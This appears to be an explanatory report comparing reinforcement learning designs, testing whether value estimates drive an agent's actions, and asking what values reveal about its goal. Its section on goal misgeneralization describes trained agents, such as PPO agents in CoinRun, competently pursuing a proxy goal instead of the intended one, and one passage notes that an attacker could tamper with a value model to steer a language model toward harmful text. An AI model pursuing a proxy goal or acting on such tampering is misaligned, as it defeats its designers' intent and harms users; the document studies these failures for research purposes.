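# When a reinforcement learning agent's value estimates reveal its goal: value-based, actor-critic and pure policy-gradient designs compared

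## What values, policies and goals are, and three ways to train an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, to control robots and, in recent years, to improve language models. Many of these agents contain a part that estimates how much reward is still to come. An observer might infer the agent's goal from this estimate, for example that the agent is trying to reach a coin if the estimate rises as the coin comes nearer. How far this inference holds depends on the agent's design, particularly on whether the agent uses the estimate to choose actions.

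### States, returns and values

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, divide time into steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a state $S_t$, which describes its situation, and selects an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, always a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. An agent's history is then a string of the form

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \ldots$$

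The rule that produces the rewards is part of the environment. An agent may have learned a lot about that rule but cannot change it at will.

What the agent should maximize is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward matters, and near 1 distant rewards count almost in full.

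The rest of this section uses an invented example. Seven cells lie in a row, with a wall beyond cell 7. During training, a coin is always in cell 7, beside the wall. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From cell 4, the agent needs three steps to the right, so the return is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. If it takes one step left before heading right, it needs five steps, and the return falls to $0.9^4 \times 10$, or about 6.56.

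A policy is the agent's way of acting. Formally it assigns a probability to each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s)$$

Values are averages of the return under a given policy. The state value $V$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards, and the Q-value is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

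The difference between them is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Under a policy that always walks right, cell 4 has a value of 8.1. Stepping left from there has a Q-value of 6.56, so its advantage is −1.54. Stepping right has an advantage of zero because the policy already does that. The same cell would have different values under a different policy.

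An agent hardly ever has these exact quantities, so it uses estimates, usually the outputs of a neural network. A value readout is any output of an agent that estimates future reward, whether as a Q-value or a state value. The agent can learn such estimates by averaging the returns that followed each state. It can also use the fact that the return from one step equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. In the corridor, cell 5 has the value 9, so cell 4 has the value $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. It speeds up learning, but an error in one estimate can spread to others.

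### Three update rules

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, learns Q-values and nothing else. After each step it makes one correction:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\big]$$

The bracket holds the gap between a fresh target (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old estimate. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. The rule changes an estimate of return and contains no action probabilities at all. Behaviour comes from a second rule, the greedy choice, which takes whichever action has the highest estimate:

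$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

During training, the agent usually breaks this rule at random now and then to explore. Sutton and Barto write that the policies of such methods "would not even exist without the action-value estimates". The best-known of these methods is DQN, the deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. Under the greedy rule, an update alters the preferred action only when it changes which estimate is highest, so a tiny correction may change behaviour even though a large one may not.

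REINFORCE, published by Williams in 1992, goes to the other extreme and learns only a policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The agent plays an episode to the end, looks up the return that followed each action, and applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term makes the agent more likely to repeat $A_t$ in that state. (This is the undiscounted form; with discounting, Sutton and Barto multiply each step by $\gamma^t$.) An action followed by a high return gains more probability than one followed by a low return. The method estimates no values, and it learns slowly because individual returns vary widely between episodes.

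A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return. The baseline is a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Because the action probabilities sum to one, subtracting it leaves the direction of the update unchanged on average, and it can cut the noise considerably. The baseline need not come from a learned value function. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the algorithms for language models listed in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline for each answer.

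Actor-critic methods learn both things. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value estimate $\hat v$ with parameters $w$ of its own. In the simplest version both learn from one number, which compares the critic's estimate before a step with its estimate afterwards:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, \hat v(S_{t+1}, w) - \hat v(S_t, w)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\, \delta_t\, \nabla_w \hat v(S_t, w)$$

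The left-hand update makes an action more likely if the step turned out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turned out worse. The right-hand update corrects the critic's estimate. When the critic is accurate, $\delta_t$ equals the action's advantage on average. The agent can learn before the episode ends because the critic's estimate of the next state's value stands in for the rewards still to come.

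The rules treat the same event in the corridor differently. Suppose the agent steps left from cell 4 and then walks right to the coin, and that any estimates it has are already accurate.

- Q-learning keeps the estimate for the left step at 6.56. The greedy choice in cell 4 remains "right", because 8.1 is higher.
- Plain REINFORCE makes the left step more likely, since the return that followed it was positive. Left loses out only in the long run, because episodes that go straight to the coin earn more and so raise the probability of "right" by more.
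- The actor-critic rule gives $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 7.29 - 8.1 = -1.54$ and makes the left step less likely at once.

The names of these families overlap, which causes some confusion. Sutton and Barto call any method that climbs the gradient of performance with respect to the policy's parameters a policy-gradient method, whether or not it also learns a value function. PPO (proximal policy optimization) therefore counts as a policy-gradient method, although it usually has a critic. Murphy classifies it as "policy-based", while two recent textbooks, *Learning to Play* (2026) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), list it with the actor-critic methods. Both descriptions are correct, so knowing that an agent was trained "with policy gradients" isn't enough to tell whether it has a value readout.

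"Critic" also has more than one meaning. Sutton and Barto use it only for value estimates used in bootstrapping, so by their definition REINFORCE with a learned baseline has no critic. Murphy and many others use it for any learned value function that helps train a policy. The broader definition suits this report better, because the estimate affects the policy only through training, whether or not it is used in bootstrapping.

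| Design | What training produces | What picks the action afterwards | Familiar members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based | Q-values | the highest Q-value | Q-learning, DQN |
| Actor-critic | a policy and a value estimate | the policy | A2C (advantage actor-critic), PPO |
| Policy gradient without a critic | a policy | the policy | REINFORCE, GRPO |

### The goal an agent appears to pursue

Textbooks equate an agent's goal with its reward, which is a reasonable way to set a task, but a trained agent may behave in new surroundings as though it had learned a different task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward function $R$ used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward function $R'$ that the agent's behaviour appears to optimize. From here on, "goal"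 means the behavioural objective.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

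A poor score on new levels is not enough to establish this, since an agent that gets stuck or blunders about also scores poorly. To tell the cases apart, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a distinction by Orseau and others between agents, whose behaviour an objective explains, and devices, which merely execute some fixed policy. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a policy did. One can ask how probable it is if an unknown objective $R$ lies behind it, and how probable if an unknown device $d$ does, averaging in each case over a prior $\eta$:

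$$P_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta(d)\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)$ exceeds $P_{\text{device}}(\tau)$. Given a trajectory $\tau$, the probability of each candidate goal $R$ is $P(R \mid \tau) \propto \eta(R)\,P(\tau \mid R)$.

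The definition worked as intended in a small gridworld, where the candidate goals were the accessible squares. A policy that kept walking to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route and moved at random once its starting point changed. A policy that found the goal wherever it lay also scored 0.9999. Comparing probabilities therefore detects goal-directed behaviour of any kind, and the low-reward condition is needed to distinguish the wrong goal from the right one.

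That condition is vague. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never define what counts as low. They also concede that a useful prior over objectives is hard to write down and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. In practice, people attribute a behavioural objective by argument and experiment, and more than one may fit. The CoinRun agents could have been heading right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and further tests were needed to favour the first explanation.

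*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. It adds a requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Otherwise, the failure counts as one of capability. The definition requires only that the system's behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the system represent one internally. If the behavioural objective comes from behaviour alone, one can compare it with a value readout from the network without assuming that the two agree.

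Later work helps explain why training leaves the goal open. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy that pursues a proxy can be approximately optimal by the usual standard of expected reward if situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough in training. The corridor is the limiting case because the coin is always at the wall, so no amount of training there favours one over the other. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will show in unfamiliar situations.

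### Three ways for a value readout to be wrong

Suppose the corridor agent is back in cell 4, with the coin in cell 1 and nothing beside the wall, and the episode ends at either end of the row. A value readout can go wrong here in three ways. A choice mismatch means the readout favours one action and the agent takes another. A forecast error means the readout differs from the return the agent then receives. An intended-goal error means the readout assigns high value to a feature that merely accompanied the intended goal in training, such as the wall. These errors can occur separately or together.

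Suppose the readout is the same as in training, 8.1 for "right" and 6.56 for "left", and the agent walks right and earns nothing. The forecast was off by 8.1. There is also an intended-goal error, because the estimate depends on the wall and not on the coin. But there is no choice mismatch. A readout can therefore correctly indicate the agent's goal, in this case reaching the wall, even when its reward forecast is badly wrong.

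The reverse can happen if a separate policy chooses the actions. Suppose the readout follows the coin, so it is now 8.1 for "left" and 6.56 for "right", but the policy has only learned to go right. The readout has no intended-goal error, and an observer who trusted it would expect the agent to fetch the coin. Instead, the agent walks to the wall, which is a choice mismatch. The readout also has a forecast error, because it predicts a coin that the agent never collects.

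A perfect forecast can also be uninformative. If a critic has had time to learn what this right-walking policy earns in the new corridor, it correctly estimates zero for every cell on the way to the wall, which doesn't show that the agent is heading anywhere in particular. A forecast can also be wrong without the agent having a wrong goal. In a textbook example by Sutton and Barto, a Q-learning agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. It learns the values of the best path, which runs along the edge, but its random exploratory moves sometimes make it fall, so during training it collects less reward than those values predict.

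A mismatch between an agent's choices and its value estimates is easier to spot with Q-values, which rank the available actions directly, than with a critic that estimates only state values. Such a critic ranks states, so comparing its estimates with the agent's choice also requires knowing which state each action leads to.

Value-goal divergence is the general term for a mismatch between an agent's value readout and its behavioural objective. The term covers both poor value forecasts and policies that ignore the forecasts, but a remedy for the first problem may do nothing for the second.

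### Which readouts help to make the choice

A deployed agent uses a constitutive readout to choose its actions, so changing the readout can change the agent's behaviour. A training-time readout helps compute updates during training, but the trained agent does not use it when it acts. Which designs use the readout to choose actions, and which use it only in training?

The update rules initially suggest that a greedy agent's Q-values determine its actions, that an ordinary critic estimates value for use in training but does not choose actions, and that plain REINFORCE has no value estimates. A choice mismatch is therefore impossible for the greedy agent, apart from any deliberate randomness, but possible for the actor-critic agent. Langosco and colleagues report that in CoinRun, the critic's estimates and the actor's behaviour pointed to different proxies.

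But the kind of value an agent learns does not determine whether its value estimates are constitutive. Murphy's overview includes two methods, DDPG and soft actor-critic, that learn a Q-function but act through a separate policy. An agent with a separate policy may also use its value estimates to search ahead while it plays, which makes them constitutive.

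## Checking whether a value estimate affects the action

We can test whether a value readout is constitutive by replacing it with other numbers and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. The test has four steps.

1. Write down the rule the deployed agent uses to act, including any search, filter or random sampling that comes between the network and the action. The training code may use a different rule.
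2. List the network outputs that this rule reads. Include outputs that matter only indirectly, for example by deciding when the agent stops searching.
3. Freeze the network's weights, overwrite the value readout, and compare the action probabilities before and after.
4. Repeat at every search budget and sampling setting the agent uses in deployment.

The weights have to stay frozen because otherwise updates based on the altered estimates would change the agent's policy, and the test would detect an effect of training.

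Let $\pi_v(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the deployed agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ when the readout gives $v$, and let $v'$ be the replacement. The size of the effect is

$$D(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi_v(a \mid s) - \pi_{v'}(a \mid s)\big|$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the agent abandons everything it did before. The readout is constitutive if $D$ is above zero for some state and some replacement. One such case is enough, but a run of zeros proves little, since another replacement might have worked. A firm negative has to come from steps 1 and 2. If the action rule reads neither the value nor anything computed from it, no replacement can make a difference.

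### The coin case in numbers

Suppose three agents stand in the corridor with the coin to their right. The first is a Q-learning agent with estimates of 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for "left". It turns right. If we raise the estimate for "left" to 1.0, it turns left, so $D = 1$.

The greedy rule picks the action with the highest estimate, so replacing the estimates changes the action only if it reverses their ranking. Raising "left" from 0.1 to 0.8 leaves the agent walking right, and so does adding 5 to both estimates.

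The second agent has a PPO actor that chooses "right" with 95% probability. Its critic estimates the value of each state, not each action, so the closest equivalent is to set the critic's estimate to 1.0 for the cell on the left and 0.1 for the cell on the right. The actor doesn't use these estimates to choose an action, so the probability of "right" stays at 95%. The third agent, which uses REINFORCE, has no value estimate to overwrite.

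Watching the first two agents might not reveal this difference. If the Q-learning agent picks a random action 10% of the time, it goes right 95% of the time (90% by choice and 5% by chance), the same as the PPO agent. After the overwrite, the Q-learning agent goes right 5% of the time, while the PPO agent stays at 95%.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, describe a similar test as an illustration but do not run it. Replacing the value network with a random function after training would not affect an actor-critic agent, but AlphaZero, a board-game program that searches ahead using its value estimates, would play almost at random.

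Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, come close to measuring the effect. They trained one network to imitate the actions in a fixed dataset and, separately, a critic to estimate Q-values. In deployment the imitator $q$ proposes $N$ actions for a situation $x$, and the agent takes the one that the critic scores highest:

$$a = \arg\max_{a_i \in \{a_1, \ldots, a_N\}} \hat Q(x, a_i), \qquad a_i \sim q(\cdot \mid x)$$

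On a simulated task of moving two cubes, the agent succeeded 62.40% of the time when the critic chose among 32 proposals, but only 6.67% of the time when the choice was random. The experiment didn't measure action probabilities, but success couldn't have fallen that far unless the actions changed. An unchanged success rate would have been much weaker evidence, since different actions can earn the same score.

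### Search budgets and sampling settings

The critic in that experiment affects the action only when there are multiple proposals to compare. With one proposal ($N = 1$), the agent carries it out whatever the critic's estimate, and success was 5.33%. With two proposals ($N = 2$) and the same trained networks, success was 69.33%, so the critic's estimate had a large effect.

The number of proposals an agent chooses among during training may be a poor guide to the number it uses once deployed. *DexWAC* (2026), a system for dexterous robot manipulation, chooses the proposal with the highest Q-value from 8 in the imagined episodes that train its critic, and from 32 on the deployed robot.

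Larger budgets also give the critic's errors more chance to affect which action is chosen. Success in the cube task peaked at 77.07% with four proposals, then fell to 62.40% with 32. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) found the same pattern in a problem where the exact values are known. It used critics trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match actions with the goals they lead to. As candidates were added, the critic's score for the chosen action rose while the action's true value fell.

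Agents that search ahead have a similar threshold. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which looks ahead by running simulations that each follow one line of possible actions a little further. It ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. With only one simulation, it selects moves using only its policy network, and it still played Atari well. A tester who used one simulation to save time would conclude that the value estimate has no effect on the action, but at the normal setting it does.

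Sampling settings can hide an effect too. MuZero counts how often its simulations tried each action, $N(a)$, and picks actions with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls the randomness. Suppose that an overwrite shifts the counts for two actions from 30 and 20 to 27 and 23. At $T = 1$ the first action's probability drops from 60% to 54%, and at $T = 0.25$ from about 84% to 65%. If the agent always takes the most-tried action, nothing changes at all. Comparing the counts as well as the final choice would reveal the shift.

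### How common algorithms come out

The table assumes that each agent is deployed in the usual way for its algorithm.

| Algorithm | How the trained agent acts | Value readout | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | takes the action with the highest Q-value | constitutive | The rule compares Q-values and nothing else. |
| QT-Opt | samples possible actions and searches for the best one under Q | constitutive | Q-values direct the search and decide the result. There is no separate actor. |
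| DDPG, SAC | uses the actor's output | training-time | The Q-function helped train the actor, but the action rule doesn't read it. |
| A2C, PPO | samples from the actor or takes its most probable action | training-time | The critic only supplies advantages for updates. |
| REINFORCE, GRPO | samples from the policy or takes its most probable action | none | Observed returns, or a group's average score, replace learned estimates. |
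| AlphaZero, MuZero | searches ahead and acts on the visit counts | constitutive when the search compares actions | Value estimates steer the visits. With one simulation, MuZero uses its policy alone. |

DQN, QT-Opt and DDPG all learn a Q-function. DQN can list every action and compare their values, which is impossible when an action is, say, a set of continuous joint movements. QT-Opt, a method for robotic grasping, deals with this by sampling actions, scoring them with Q and sampling again near the best ones. DDPG trains an actor to do the job in one step. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) gives the usual objective for such an actor, with the critic's parameters $\theta_C$ held fixed:

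$$J(\theta_A) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,Q(s, \pi(s;\theta_A);\theta_C)\,\big]$$

During training, changing $Q$ changes what the actor learns. Afterwards the action is just $\pi(s;\theta_A)$, and $Q$ no longer appears.

An algorithm's name gives only a first guess at its design. Leave-one-out PPO, a method for language models, has no critic despite its name. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Putting the Value Back in RL* that it compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a variant of MuZero that belongs with DQN, because it has one Q-value head (the output layer for Q-values) in place of the policy and value heads, and they ran it without search.

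### Editing a body that actor and critic share

Many actor-critic agents use a single network with a shared body and two heads, one for the action probabilities and one for the value. In these agents, overwriting the value head's output is a different experiment from changing the shared body so that the value head outputs a different number.

Suppose the body of the PPO agent in the corridor computes two features, $h_1 = 0.9$ and $h_2 = 0.24$. The value head outputs $h_1$. The policy head computes the log-odds of going right as $3h_1 + h_2 = 2.94$, which gives a probability of 95%. If a tester replaces the value output with 0.1, the probability stays at 95%. If the tester instead sets $h_1$ itself to 0.1, the value output is also 0.1, but the log-odds fall to 0.54 and the probability of going right drops to 63%.

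The second experiment shows that the policy uses a feature that the value head also uses, but it doesn't show that the agent uses its value estimate to choose actions. Interpretability researchers can easily confuse the two when they find a direction in the body's activity that tracks value, push the activity along it and see the behaviour change. If the value head has weights $w$ and the policy head has a weight matrix $W$, moving the body's output by $\varepsilon w$ shifts the policy head's scores by $\varepsilon W w$. The action probabilities stay the same only if every score shifts by the same amount, and the usual training doesn't force that.

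When the actor and critic share a network, the critic's loss also changes the features that the policy uses. Separate networks avoid this problem. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026), a physics application of actor-critic learning, notes that with separate networks the critic's loss adds nothing directly to the actor's gradient. The critic then affects the actor only through the advantages it supplies.

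A value head can also help choose the action when it shares a network with the policy. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) describes a recommendation system with a small value head on top of the policy's network. The system uses this head to decide which partial results to extend as it builds a recommendation, so overwriting the head's output can change the recommendation. Editing the shared network can change it through either the value head or the policy. To separate these effects, a tester can edit the shared network while holding the head's output at its original value. Any remaining change in the recommendation must come through the policy.

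### Putting a discarded critic back to work

The table lists PPO's critic as a training-time readout because people normally deploy only the actor. But the critic still exists after training unless someone deletes it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Don't throw away your value model!* that language model developers rarely saved or released their critics. Liu's team kept the critic and used it in decoding, the process that turns a language model's probabilities into text.

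PPO-MCTS chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) using Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method used in Go programs. The actor proposes likely next tokens. Each simulation then follows a path through the possible continuations, favouring tokens with a high estimated value, a high probability under the actor and few visits so far. The critic scores the unfinished text at the end of the path, and the search uses this score to update the value estimates of the tokens that led there. After a set number of simulations, the method chooses a token according to how often the search visited it. For example, when the task was to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." positively, the actor's first choice was "bad", but the search chose "person".

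The largest gains came in steering the sentiment of text from GPT-2-large, an early language model. With 50 simulations per token, the share of continuations with the desired sentiment rose from 52.44% to 86.72% for positive text and from 65.28% to 91.09% for negative text. In a second task, the average of the worst toxicity score per prompt fell from 0.1880 to 0.1241. The gains in the other two tasks were small. On common-sense questions, where the model first wrote down relevant knowledge, accuracy rose from 58.69% to 59.11%, and a chatbot's average reward rose from 1.7176 to 1.7532.

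The critic accounts for only part of the improvement in the sentiment result. With one simulation and one candidate token, the search can only return the actor's most probable token, so the critic cannot affect the output. This setting still reached 64.06% on positive text, so part of the improvement over 52.44% comes from taking the most probable token instead of sampling. When Liu and colleagues kept the full search but replaced the critic with the reward model that had scored texts in training, they got 81.00%. Training the actor for ten times as many steps, without search, gave 86.34%, though the text was less fluent.

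Another of their comparisons shows why the overwriting test measures actions instead of scores. The critic picked the best of 50 finished continuations for the system to return, so its readout was constitutive. But the success rate was 51.47%, slightly below that of the actor alone.

By their rough estimate, decoding takes $2S$ times as long with $S$ simulations per token, or 100 times as long with 50, although reusing parts of the search tree reduces this. They also warn that an attacker could tamper with the value model, in the same way as the overwriting test, to steer the system towards harmful text that the actor alone would not have produced.

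Sareen and colleagues describe a shift in language model training towards methods such as GRPO, which save memory by omitting the value network and so leave no critic to reuse for search. They instead train the language model to judge its own answers during the same reinforcement learning run. The model learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the solution's score. Using these scores to choose among many sampled solutions raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by more than 20% over the same training without them. The system can also use the scores to control how long the model reasons, by extending the reasoning until the score passes a threshold. An agent trained with GRPO can therefore have a constitutive readout, which a tester would miss by looking only at the name of the training algorithm.

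Other systems train a value model for search. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained one to predict whether a small reasoning model, starting from a partial solution, would reach the right answer. During search, the value model scores blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the system continues from the best. On four sets of competition problems, with a budget of 256 generations, the small model averaged 45.7% with guided search, against 39.7% with a simple majority vote among its answers. Using the value model only to weight the votes gave 43.2%, which is more than half of the gain without guided search.

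The same value model also helped two larger reasoning models, raising one from 50.5% to 56.4% and the other from 59.6% to 61.0%. It had been trained to predict how often the small model succeeds, so it influenced the choices of agents whose returns it had never learned to predict. A readout can therefore be part of how an agent chooses its actions without predicting that agent's own success. For programming problems, *ReST-RL* (2025) likewise trains a separate value model and uses it to guide a tree search and pick the final answer.

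A critic kept from ordinary PPO training may be a poor guide for this kind of search. *TPPO* (2026) tested whether a standard critic could tell if a language model's prospects had risen or fallen between two points in its reasoning. The critic agreed with estimates from repeated sampling 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. If a search over short steps used such a critic, the value estimates would help determine the action, but their influence would probably be mostly noise.

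In robotics, adding a critic to a finished policy has become a common option. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which a robot's policy proposes several short sequences of actions and a critic picks one. Lin and colleagues used the same method with an actor that the critic had already helped to train. On a simulated puzzle, the actor succeeded 32.0% of the time alone and 63.6% of the time when the critic chose between two of the actor's proposals. When the actor worked alone, the critic was only a training-time readout. Choosing between proposals made it constitutive as well, because its estimates then helped determine the action.

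*Generative Value Classifier* (2026) directly compares the two uses of a critic. In the first version, the critic picks the best of several sampled actions each time the robot acts. In the second, the critic trains an actor, which then chooses actions without it. On one simulated manipulation task, both versions reached 96%, although the second learned more slowly. On a harder task, the first version reached 91%, but the second did not work with any setting the researchers tried.

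## How much a Q-function, a critic or a policy can reveal about the goal

A state can have a high value because it is rewarding in itself or because it leads to a reward, so an observer who knows that an agent chooses its actions with a value readout still does not know the agent's goal. In the corridor, cell 6 has a value of 10 and cell 5 a value of 9, but only the coin in cell 7 gives a reward. To infer the goal from the values, the observer has to distinguish states that are rewarding in themselves from states that only lead to a reward.

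### Recovering reward from exact values

With an optimal Q-function, this takes one subtraction. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, so

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The average covers the states the action may lead to, and a state that ends the episode counts as zero. The formula gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the step right from cell 5 and 10 − 0 = 10 for the step right from cell 6. Across the whole corridor, it assigns all the reward to the step that reaches the coin.

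The observer needs to know the discount and how the environment responds to actions. With a discount of 1 instead of 0.9, the same Q-values would yield rewards of −0.9 for the step from cell 4 and −1 for the step from cell 5, as if walking were penalized. The observer also needs to know which policy the Q-values describe. If they describe a policy $\pi$ other than the best one, the observer has to replace the maximum over next actions with the average over $\pi$'s next actions.

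Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that in both cases an exact Q-function determines the expected reward of every action in every state. It does not determine how the reward depends on which state the action leads to. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, an expected reward of 5 could mean a reward of 5 in both states, or 10 in one and 0 in the other.

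A critic that estimates only state values gives less:

$$r_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V_\pi(s')\big]$$

This is the reward averaged over the actions the policy would take. If an actor picks two actions equally often, rewards of 1 and 1 produce the same average as rewards of 2 and 0. The formula gives no information about an action the policy never takes. Skalse and colleagues note that the values of a known policy determine the reward completely only if the reward depends on the current state alone.

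A critic learns from the training reward, so at best the formula recovers that reward. A separate actor may pursue something else, as in CoinRun. Q-values are more closely tied to behaviour in an agent that acts greedily on them. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation for optimal Q-values has exactly one solution for a given reward. Any table of Q-values, accurate or not, is therefore the optimal Q-function for the reward that the subtraction recovers from it. The greedy agent acts optimally for that reward, so the reward is a candidate for the agent's behavioural objective.

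### Advantages in the action probabilities

Some policies carry information about values even though they have no value output. This happens when training pays the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, a set-up known as entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy under such a bonus. In a single state, the agent picks probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximize

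$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$$

Here $Q$ includes any bonuses still to come, and $\alpha$ is now a temperature, not a step size. It sets how much randomness is worth. Define

$$V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha}$$

The choice of $V$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the second definition gives $Q = V + \alpha \ln \pi^*$, and putting this into the objective turns it into

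$$V(s) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}$$

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms,

$$\alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is an advantage, called a soft advantage because the values include the randomness bonus. If a policy of this kind goes right in cell 4 with 95% probability, the Q-value of "right" exceeds that of "left" by $\alpha \ln(0.95/0.05)$, or $2.94\alpha$. The observer also has to know the temperature $\alpha$, because doubling both it and the rewards gives the same policy, so the probabilities alone do not determine the scale of the reward.

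Schulman and colleagues use a more general form, in which the agent pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\bar\pi$ and the advantage is $\alpha \ln(\pi/\bar\pi)$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or critic. Each token counts as an action, and the reference is the model before this training. In one example they introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, a salary of 250k and a management position. The log-ratio picked out the wrong tokens and changed little elsewhere. They also used beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. In theory this should work like a search guided by a value function, and five beams raised the model's win rate against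 the preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more beams the answers grew very long and the win rate fell.

The relation holds for the optimum of the regularized objective. Without a bonus or penalty, the best policy normally takes one action with certainty, so further training can push the probability of a slightly worse action as close to zero as that of a terrible one. The log-probabilities of an agent trained with plain REINFORCE may therefore reflect how long it was trained as much as how good the actions are. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) treats ordinary Q-learning as the limit in which the temperature falls to zero. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the relation to motivate a search for value-predicting neurons inside the network, but the relation concerns only the network's outputs, so whether such neurons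 exist must be tested separately.

### Two rewards, one policy

Different rewards can produce the same advantages. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero wherever an episode ends, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode the added terms cancel in pairs, because each step adds $\gamma\Phi$ of the state it reaches and the next step, discounted once more, subtracts the same amount. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every course of action from $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best one does not change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves this, and also proves that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number,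 no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best course of action without further knowledge of the environment.

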